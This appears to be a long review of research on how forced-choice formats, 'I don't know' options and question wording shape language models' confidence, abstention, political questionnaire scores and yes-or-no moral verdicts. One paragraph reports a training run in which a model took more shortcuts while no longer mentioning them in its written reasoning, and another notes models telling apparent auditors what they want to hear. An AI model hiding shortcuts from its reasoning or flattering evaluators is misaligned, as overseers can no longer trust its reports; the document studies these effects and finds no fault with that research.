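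No published study appears to isolate the effect of banning hedging in frontier models. To do so, researchers would need to change only whether the model may write words like "probably", and keep the length limit, the options and the amount of reasoning the same. They would also need to ask the model for a probability in a separate conversation. If the answers and probabilities stayed the same, the ban would have changed only the wording.

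### Adding and removing "I don't know"

There is more evidence about abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three current models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, with and without "Unknown" as a third option. They conclude that the option makes models abstain on problems they can solve. Averaged over the three models and two sets of problems, the results are:

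| | Without "Unknown" | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Wrong | 20.7% | 6.0% |
| "Unknown" | – | 34.5% |
| Right, as a share of true-or-false answers given | 79.3% | 90.8% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | 59 | 54 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 3 points | 17 | 42 |

When the models could answer "Unknown", they got fewer problems right, but the true-or-false answers they did give were more often right. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same trade-off in people who could decline to answer. The option lowered the models' scores when an error lost them 1 point, but raised their scores when an error lost them 3.

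Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option from the problems on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers read this as evidence of bias rather than inability. But we would also expect 66% if the models could solve about a third of these problems and guessed on the rest (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). Most of the "Unknown" answers may therefore have reflected real doubt.

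Two further results support the researchers' view more strongly. In 40.6% of the cases where the models chose "Unknown", they had already reached the correct verdict in their written reasoning, according to a program that read it. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, they said the problem was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time, although every problem had an answer.

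The "Unknown" option may also have meant something different from "I don't know". The full sets of logic problems include some whose premises don't determine the answer, and for those "Unknown" is correct. A model that chooses it may be mistakenly claiming that the premises don't determine the answer, instead of abstaining. This could explain why adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and other subjects had little effect, with the models choosing it on at most 7.4% of those questions.

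When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose those words almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". The researchers take this as a sign that models imitate abstention without being uncertain. However, one model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests that it was expressing doubt in the only way available.

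An instruction can change abstention rates as much as adding an extra option can. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 72.2% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt urged caution and on 34.6% when it mentioned abstention neutrally. A single abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows. But under both prompts, and in all eight comparisons, models abstained more often where their answers were wrong than where they were right. The wording changed the threshold for answering without removing the models' ability to distinguish doubtful answers.

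The same study found that models' stated confidence was usually a better predictor of whether they would abstain than of whether they were right. A stated confidence of 90% may partly reflect the model's decision to answer. If so, forcing a model to answer could raise its stated confidence without making the answer more likely to be right, though the study did not test this.

Some older models hardly ever abstained unless told to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions on which the correct response was always to abstain. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question by default. When told to abstain if they lacked evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. A program that always abstained would have scored perfectly, so the improvement doesn't show that the models could tell when to answer.

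The wording of the option to decline can matter too. The frontier models in Aggarwal's study could always decline, but many still predicted share prices. In pilot runs, an option labelled "unknowable", or a note that 50% meant a coin flip, suppressed the effect of the data panel.

A model that abstains readily isn't necessarily well calibrated when it does answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* scored 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented people and things, recent events, obscure facts and details missing from a document. Combined scores for restraint and calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, but models that showed more restraint were not reliably better calibrated. With only 14 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, researchers studying how a format affects calibration should measure confidence directly rather than infer it from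 abstention.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they are free to decline. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words. The company publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives the definition:

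hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not right, including refusals

Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Another gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45. Both have a hallucination rate of 50%, because each gives a wrong answer to half the questions it doesn't get right. But 25% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 82% of the second's, so the rate doesn't measure how far a user can trust the answers a model gives.

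Rates differ greatly between current models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. Both models ran at maximum effort. By November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

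A low rate can come from extreme caution, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Artificial Analysis therefore scores accuracy separately and gives it twice the weight in its overall index.

Because of these differences, removing "I don't know" would affect some models far more than others. When they didn't give the right answer, GPT-5.6 Sol declined only about 8% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon about 96%. Forcing an answer would therefore change little for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would turn nearly all of Gemini 4 Argon's refusals into guesses. A survey that required an answer to every question would make the two models look much more alike than they are.

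### When training changes what a model admits

Training can also change abstention and disclosure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that taught a model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. Confident errors became less common during training, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same. The developers counted a hedged answer as an abstention, not as right or wrong, partly so that the model would still offer a tentative answer where one was useful.

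Training can also stop a model from admitting to a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This shows why a developer who penalised hedging in training couldn't conclude from the missing hedges that the model had become more certain. It doesn't show that a prompt banning "probably" would have a similar effect, because the penalty acted over many rounds of training and concerned shortcuts, not doubt.

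## Political and value questionnaires given to models

Questions about taxes or abortion have no answer key, so researchers can't mark a forced reply right or wrong. They can only compare it with what the same model says when they ask the question differently. Röttger and colleagues did this with the Political Compass Test in 2024, and much of the later research extends or disputes what they found.

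### The Political Compass study

Röttger and colleagues first looked for earlier papers that had given the test to language models, and found 12. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four listed answers, and all 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5.

The test has 62 propositions and no neutral option. The answers determine a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. The researchers gave the propositions to ten models, all now obsolete, using five increasingly forceful prompts. The first listed the options without telling the model to choose. The second told it to answer only with the label, and the third added that it had to pick an option. The fourth warned that the user would lose their job if it didn't, and the fifth added that the user's grandmother would also die. An answer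 was valid only if it picked exactly one option.

| Models | Valid answers without force | Response to force |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with every forcing prompt |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid answers with the mildest forcing prompt |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Most valid answers with the mildest forcing prompt |
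| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None, and one answer of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or none valid |

Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers to the unforced prompt. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%, so most of the answers that the test would discard had some content. Forcing also did not work equally well on every model. GPT-4 hardly ever complied, so a study that depends on forced answers would mostly describe other models.

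The researchers then reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They tested every version on the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording produced contradictions like this on 23 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. Each model's overall position moved by about 3 points between the two most distant wordings, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass in 2020.

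The comparison with Biden and Trump makes the models look more erratic than they were. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Under their reconstruction, someone who answers at random gets economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the highest and lowest of ten random attempts would typically be about 6 points apart. Rewording the questions changed many individual answers, but neither model moved by more than about half that distance, and both stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

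Finally, Röttger and colleagues removed the list of answers and told the models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-4 sorted the texts into agreement, disagreement and neither, and its labels almost always matched those of human readers. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

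So many separate changes of view would be unlikely to all go in the same direction. A general tendency to agree with listed propositions, or to argue against them in prose, explains the pattern better. In a sample of 200 texts that the researchers read themselves, 79% disagreed with the proposition. The texts also had to take a side, so the experiment compares two kinds of forced answer. It doesn't show what the models would have written if they could have stayed neutral.

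### The argument that forcing reveals hidden leanings

Some researchers think forced choices can reveal what a model really thinks. Vahid Ghafouri and colleagues, quoted by Röttger and colleagues, wrote in 2023 that a forced-choice prompt offers a model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". On this view, the model has political leanings, its developers have trained it to cover them with disclaimers, and a forced choice gets past these. Survey research offers some support by analogy, since Krosnick and colleagues found that leaving out a "no opinion" option did not make people's answers less consistent.

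If the argument is right, a model's forced answers should stay much the same when researchers reword the question or reorder the options, and the model should reject the opposite of a statement it accepts. It should show the same leaning in other tasks, regardless of who seems to be asking. It would also help to know whether models that say they have no opinions, but still argue for one side, choose that side when forced.

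Debevc and colleagues provide the best evidence of a political leaning. They sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, labels and option order for each of eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, then averaged each model's results. Most of the models came out libertarian-left. Averaging puts a model at the centre if it answers at random or always picks the same label or position. Without it, a model that always picked the first option would land 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis. An average well away from the centre therefore suggests that the model is responding to the propositions, although a model that agreed with everything could also end up there.

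The same study shows why a single forced answer is weak evidence. The models' positions changed with the wording of the instruction, the language, the answer format, and whether the model wrote a free answer before choosing an option. Scores near the centre are especially easy to misread. The smallest model's score might have suggested moderate views, but its answers were no more consistent than if it had ignored the propositions, even when the prompt gave it a political role to play.

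A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put 587 political questions to six models, sometimes after an opening line in which the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. It concludes that these tests capture sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. If that is right, even a question with no introduction isn't neutral, because the model may respond to the kind of person who usually sends such questions. A forced answer could then be stable without reflecting the model's own leaning.

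It is also unclear whether the leaning exists before a model is trained to reply. According to Debevc and colleagues, the usual explanation for libertarian-left scores is that models absorb the preferences of the people who rate their replies. If so, the same stage of training produces both the leaning and the disclaimers, and there is no obvious reason to call one more genuine than the other. If the leaning instead comes from the text a model learned from earlier, it should be visible in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to reply.

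### Order, labels and agreement

Questionnaires have not revealed clear leanings in base models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They read the probability of each option letter as the first token. All the models had a marked tendency to favour the letter "A", so the researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. They then measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalised entropy:

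H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k options. H is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always gives the same answer. A 90–10 split between two options scores 0.47. The base models scored close to 1 on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer "no".

A model's answers can average out evenly across option orders because it gives the options about equal probability in every order, or because it always chooses "A", so that each option wins whenever it is listed first. Neither pattern shows a leaning toward a particular answer. But census questions ask for facts about a person, such as their sex or whether they have given birth, that don't apply to a language model. An even split on those questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model would answer a question about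 taxes.

The paper's abstract says that models trend towards random answers "across the board". This is too strong for models trained to follow instructions, whose answers varied much more from question to question than other models' did. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but even they were closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These results undermine the popular practice of describing a model by the social group whose survey answers are most like its own. A model whose answers split evenly will resemble any group whose answers do too. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, in the surveys used, these were the income, ideological and religious groups with the most evenly split answers. They found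 the same general pattern in opinion surveys with thousands of questions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a recent study which found that base models' answers changed too much with the phrasing for a survey to measure their bias.

In 2023, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models show the same response biases as people. They changed survey questions in ways known to shift human answers, such as reversing the options or removing a middle category, and also in ways that people normally ignore. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models' response biases are generally not human-like.

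Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, found a closer resemblance between models and people. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, each in its original form and with 11 kinds of change, and repeated every version 25 times, for 167,400 interviews in all. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. People tend to do the same when they hear a question read aloud, though the effect is usually modest. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports the same tendency in models, with an average shift of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

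This preference for the last option may instead be a preference for high numbers, because Rupprecht and colleagues numbered the options and the last one had the highest number. The "A" bias favours the beginning of the list. In its review of this research, *GYROval* treats the size of such biases as well established but their direction as disputed, and cites experiments that trace them more to the labels than to the positions.

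Rupprecht and colleagues also removed "don't know" from the list of options, which changed the answers less than reversing the scale did. This may be because their prompt already told the models that they must pick an option. When the researchers tried a prompt without that instruction, the models rarely gave a usable label. Even with the instruction, Qwen2.5 7B gave no usable answer to 91.3% of the questions about elections.

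The evidence on agreement counts more strongly against the hidden-leanings argument. *GYROval* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Many questionnaires include statements on both sides of a trait, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". In the human samples, people who agreed more with one side tended to agree less with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82). Models that agreed more with one side also tended to agree more with its opposite (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

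If a model tends to agree with statements regardless of their content, a questionnaire with most of its statements on one side would make the model appear to favor that side. *Political Bias Audits* counts 36 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning propositions in the Political Compass Test, so such a model would give more right-wing answers than left-wing ones. Because of this risk, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested political bias with open-ended questions as well as a five-point scale of agreement.

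### Short answers, long answers and votes

A real political leaning should also appear outside the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The models' answers were closest to those of the left. But when asked how they would vote in Swiss referenda, the models agreed most with two centrist parties. Two models voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether these were progressive or conservative.

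A vote is also a definite answer, so forcing can't explain why the votes differ from the questionnaire answers. Models seem to respond differently to abstract policy questions than to concrete proposals. A person might also favour higher taxes in principle and reject a particular tax bill, but a questionnaire that doesn't predict votes is a poor guide to how a model will handle actual policies.

Models' questionnaire answers can match their free text just as poorly. *GYROval* describes a benchmark called STONIC, which compared models' answers on a standard values questionnaire with what they wrote when asked to complete a situation. The median rank correlation within a model was 0.04, close to zero. *GYROval* also cites work by Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and how they behaved in a donation task.

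Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared models' short and long answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. Choosing disclosure counted in favour of values like honesty and courage, and against privacy. They used many such choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each of 301 values. They also asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values it most preferred, and inferred a second set of preferences from the order. In five families of small open models, the two sets correlated only weakly. Training the models on human preferences or instructions improved consistency modestly.

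A weak correlation doesn't prove that length changes a model's values, because two noisy measures of the same thing can't correlate strongly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short measure × reliability of long measure)

If the reliabilities were, for illustration, 0.6 and 0.4, even a model with identical values in both kinds of answer would show a correlation of only 0.49. Nair and Wang found signs of such noise. Preferences inferred from 5 arguments matched those from 10 or 20 only weakly, and one model, OLMo, gave inconsistent long answers when the question was repeated. The long answers were also constrained, since the prompt fixed the number of arguments and told the model how to order them.

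Forced answers do well in some comparisons. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, which were asked to predict how individual Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. Across 32 million simulated responses, the predictions matched people's real answers best overall when software made the model choose one of the listed options. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not reliably help.

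The researchers also reversed the options, listed them with and without labels such as "A" and "B", and measured how well the predictions agreed across these versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers used first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to choose from the list, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own answer. A forced choice can therefore be about as stable as free text, and some of the instability that people blame on forcing may come from using first-token probabilities. Wigbels and colleagues cite experiments in which written answers were also more stable under reordering than first-token probabilities were.

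The models in this study were predicting other people's answers, though. Their success shows that forced-choice answers can reflect what a model knows about voters, but not that the model has political views of its own.

Many chat models tend towards the libertarian left on abstract questionnaires, and the tendency survives changes of wording and order when researchers average over many versions. It doesn't carry over reliably to free text or to votes on concrete proposals, so the questionnaire results don't establish that the models have hidden political leanings. Researchers can't tell from one forced "agree" whether the model was expressing this tendency, agreeing out of habit or responding to a label.

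### What could reconcile the studies

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. They found that large models' answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, related questions, languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice.

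The choice of topics explains part of the difference from Röttger and colleagues, because the same model will look less stable on a test made up largely of contested propositions. Moore and colleagues measured inconsistency on a scale where a complete reversal scores 0.46. Llama 3's answers to related questions scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. The model was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones. Some of the variation is reasonable, since someone can think euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

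Model size also affects consistency. Moore and colleagues drew their conclusion from models with at least 34 billion parameters. Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrases and free-text answers on a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, and none of Nair and Wang's models had more than 9 billion parameters. In Rupprecht and colleagues' interviews, the two most robust models often reproduced their original answers exactly on more than half the questions after a change, while the smallest did so on fewer than 5%. Newer models may be steadier still, though not all are. Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in different languages 98% of the time, while a Mistral model did so only 50% of the time.

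The studies also define consistency differently. Röttger and colleagues counted propositions on which the majority answer changed, while Moore and colleagues compared probabilities. Suppose a model gives "support" a probability of 55% with one wording and 45% with another. It looks inconsistent by the first method because its likelier answer changed, but very consistent by the second because its probabilities barely changed. This might explain Moore and colleagues' surprising finding that base models were more consistent than chat models. If a base model's answers are always close to an even split, its probabilities can't change much between wordings.

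It also weakens their comparison with people. The average inconsistency between related questions was 0.29 for the human participants and 0.19 for Llama 3. But each person gave a single definite answer, which the researchers treated as a probability of 100%. Any change of mind therefore counted as a full reversal, while a model that moved from 60% to 40% received a much smaller penalty.

Researchers who collect free-text answers must also decide what stance each one takes. Röttger and colleagues' classifier was almost perfect, but their prompt demanded a clear stance, which made the stance easy to identify. Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 to label open-ended answers, and its labels agreed well with those of two other models (0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nair and Wang inferred values from the order of arguments. A model's score can also depend on how the classifier treats evasive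 replies. An even-handed essay will look like a departure from the forced answer if it counts as "neither", but may appear to confirm that answer if the classifier has to pick a side.

These differences also make the three findings that *GYROval*'s review sets against each other less contradictory. One is about randomness, one about the strength of cultural effects and one about consistency, so they could all be true.

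*GYROval*'s results suggest that comparisons between models may be more stable than the scores themselves. Its developers gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the role, topic, language or sampling temperature changed, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. By contrast, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that superficial changes of format often shifted models' answers by more than human cultures differ from one another, so it is risky to say that a model "answers like" a particular country.

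However, a stable ranking doesn't prove a stable value. *GYROval*'s main test always showed the two options in the same order. A word-based check could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them it was the second. A model that preferred second options would therefore have kept a high rank through every change of role, topic, language and temperature. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details were not recorded.

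## Yes-or-no verdicts on moral dilemmas

A language model's preference for one answer can look like a stable value. Researchers can easily check for this with yes-or-no questions by asking the reverse question and seeing whether the answer reverses too. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. A person who answers "no" to leaving the call should answer "yes" to staying on it. Language models often answer "no" to both, so their advice depends on which question the user asks.

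*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first experiment, the models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. On the moral ones, the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. This bias could explain many "no" answers to questions like "Do you leave?", but a model that only preferred inaction would answer "yes" to "Do you stay?" In a second experiment, with 474 new participants and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, most of the models still leaned towards "no", while people did not.

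A third experiment used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models, according to 404 Media.

The bias probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. The result for the version without chat training is weak evidence by itself, because a model that splits evenly between "yes" and "no" on everything would also show no bias. That objection applies less to Centaur, whose training should have taught it to take sides as people do. Raters who judge single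 replies could easily miss the problem, because they can't tell from a sensible "no" that the model would also have said "no" to the reverse question.

### A bias towards "no", or against the claim?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with statements. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish, for instance by saying whether a contract clause was valid. A neutral question offered two answers, such as "Valid" or "Void". Braun also asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and told the models to answer only "yes" or "no".

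In English, replacing the neutral question with the plain yes-or-no one raised the number of unfavourable answers (the equivalent of "void") by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The English counts don't support that conclusion, which depends on the "disagree" version of the question, where "no" means that the clause is valid. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to that version with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question, although the two answers mean opposite things. Llama 3.1 8B chose the favourable option for 2,915 of 3,394 neutral questions. If it were consistent, it would have said "no" to "Do you disagree?" about 2,915 times, but it did so 1,390 times.

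A fairer test combines the "agree" and "disagree" versions. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of each pair, so half of its answers should be "no". Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", answering "no" 35% to 40% of the time, and GPT-4o answered "no" 51% of the time.

In every yes-or-no version, though, all five models rejected the favourable classification more often than in the neutral one. They may have become more critical when they had to judge a claim. Or the neutral question may have inflated the favourable answers, because it always listed that option first. The experiment didn't vary the wording and the order separately, so these explanations can't be distinguished.

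### Four reasons for one "yes"

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate them. The 20 dilemmas came almost word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each, an action that cost-benefit reasoning would favour conflicts with a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide or killing a tyrant. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation.

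Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of the plan? Answer only with yes or no." It may favour the plan, but it may also tend to agree with whatever it is asked, to write the word "yes", or to pick the option printed first. Any of these could produce the same one-word reply, so we can't tell from the reply which one did.

Replacing "approve" with "oppose" changes which answer favours the plan. Printing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. "Yes" is still always the affirmative verdict, so Huang also told models to answer with a letter ("A" for yes and "B" for no), then swapped the letters' meanings. The two verbs, two printed orders and two letter codes give eight forms of each question.

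Let y be 1 if an answer means "yes" and −1 if it means "no". Let v be 1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", g be 1 when "A" means "yes" and −1 when it means "no", and o be 1 when the affirmative option comes first and −1 when it comes second. Averaging over the eight forms gives

stance = average of v × y

pull towards the affirmative verdict = average of y

pull towards a letter = average of g × y

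pull towards a position = average of o × y

A model that always picks the first option has y = o on every form. Its position pull is 1, and its other three averages are zero because the positive and negative terms cancel. Similarly, a model that always approves of the plan has a stance of 1 and no other pull.

The letters need this treatment because they can also affect the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. Huang therefore repeated the test with other labels, including numbers and plus and minus signs.

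### Two models with different biases

The usual check changes only the verb. It gives an apparent bias:

apparent bias = share of "yes" to "approve" + share of "yes" to "oppose" − 1

A consistent model scores 0, one that always says "no" scores −1, and one that always says "yes" scores 1. The table compares two models answering without reasoning. Each position figure is the apparent bias minus the part due to the word.

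| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part that follows the word "yes" or "no" | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part that follows the printed position | about −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Pull towards the affirmative verdict, measured with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" less than 5% of the time, when a consistent model would do so half the time. Nearly all of this bias came from the word "no" and its position as the second option. When it answered with letters instead, the model had almost no preference for either verdict.

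Luna would pass the usual check, but when letters stood for "yes" and "no", about 71% of its answers were affirmative, so it often affirmed both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. The tendency to affirm was almost as strong with numbers (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). If the effects add up, Luna's plain yes-or-no answers combine a tendency to affirm with a roughly equal tendency to choose the word "no", and the two cancel. Luna may instead favour affirming only when it answers in code. Plain yes-or-no answers can't show which explanation is right, because in them "yes" always affirms and "no" always denies.

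Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini also showed a pull towards affirming, of +0.26 and +0.22 respectively. Across all 23 configurations, Huang reports 276 estimates of this kind. Of these, 139 differed significantly from zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 20 configurations still had at least one bias of a meaningful size.

### Are "approve" and "oppose" really opposites?

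An undecided person can truthfully say they neither approve nor oppose. Sonnet 4.5's two "no" answers might then express neutrality, which would look like bias in a forced choice.

The results with letters are good evidence against this reading. A neutral respondent should choose the letter that means "no" as readily as the word, but Sonnet 4.5's strong lean disappeared when letters replaced the words. Huang also reran the experiment on three models, using pairs of questions to ask directly about the two courses of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done. These questions leave less room to say "neither", yet the apparent bias strengthened from −0.91 to −0.96 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.94 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

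For Luna, the same change removed most of the effect. Its pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and to between +0.07 and +0.13 with the other labels, and none of these smaller values is distinguishable from zero. A pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared in the plain forms, where there had been almost none. The +0.42 therefore reflects how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", and we can't treat it as a general tendency to say yes.

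Rewording a question can also change its meaning. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several, to four OpenAI models. GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. A person can consistently think an act permissible without thinking that anyone should do it, though Himmelreich treats the two questions as equivalent. GPT-4o also refused or gave no clear answer to the "Should I" question 69% of the time, so most of the replies that weren't "yes" weren't "no" either.

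Himmelreich attributes those replies to safety training that reacts to requests for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o answered "yes" every time when the prompt kept the words "Should I" but described the scenario instead of naming it. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, showed a clearer bias toward a particular word, still answering "Yes" to the trolley question even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

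### Why close calls flip

To find out which dilemmas a format affects most, Huang needed a measure of each model's stance that didn't use yes-or-no questions. The models rated how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, in 24 differently worded versions. The average gives a stance θ, from −1 (firmly for the rule) to 1 (firmly for the course that cost-benefit reasoning favours). A logistic curve then links the stance to the answers:

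p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p₊ is the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ is the same probability when "no" endorses it. The offset m measures how far the format pushes the model towards "yes", and is negative if it pushes towards "no". The parameter s sets how sharply answers change with the stance. When s is small, even a slight leaning produces nearly the same answer every time.

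If m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the two versions give σ(0.4/0.2) = σ(2) and σ(−0.2/0.2) = σ(−1) at a stance of 0.1, and σ(6) and σ(3) at a stance of 0.9.

| Stance θ | Endorses the course when "yes" does | Endorses the course when "no" does | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The format biases the answer equally in both rows, but it reverses only the weak stance. If m is positive, the more likely verdict depends on the wording whenever θ lies between −m and m. Forced answers are therefore least reliable where the model is nearly undecided, as the simpler example with a shifted credence suggested.

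Models differ in how much of the scale counts as nearly undecided. The fit for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning gives m = −0.88. Huang trusts only the sign of that estimate, but an offset anywhere near that size would leave almost every dilemma nearly undecided. This matches Sonnet 4.5's almost constant "no" without reasoning.

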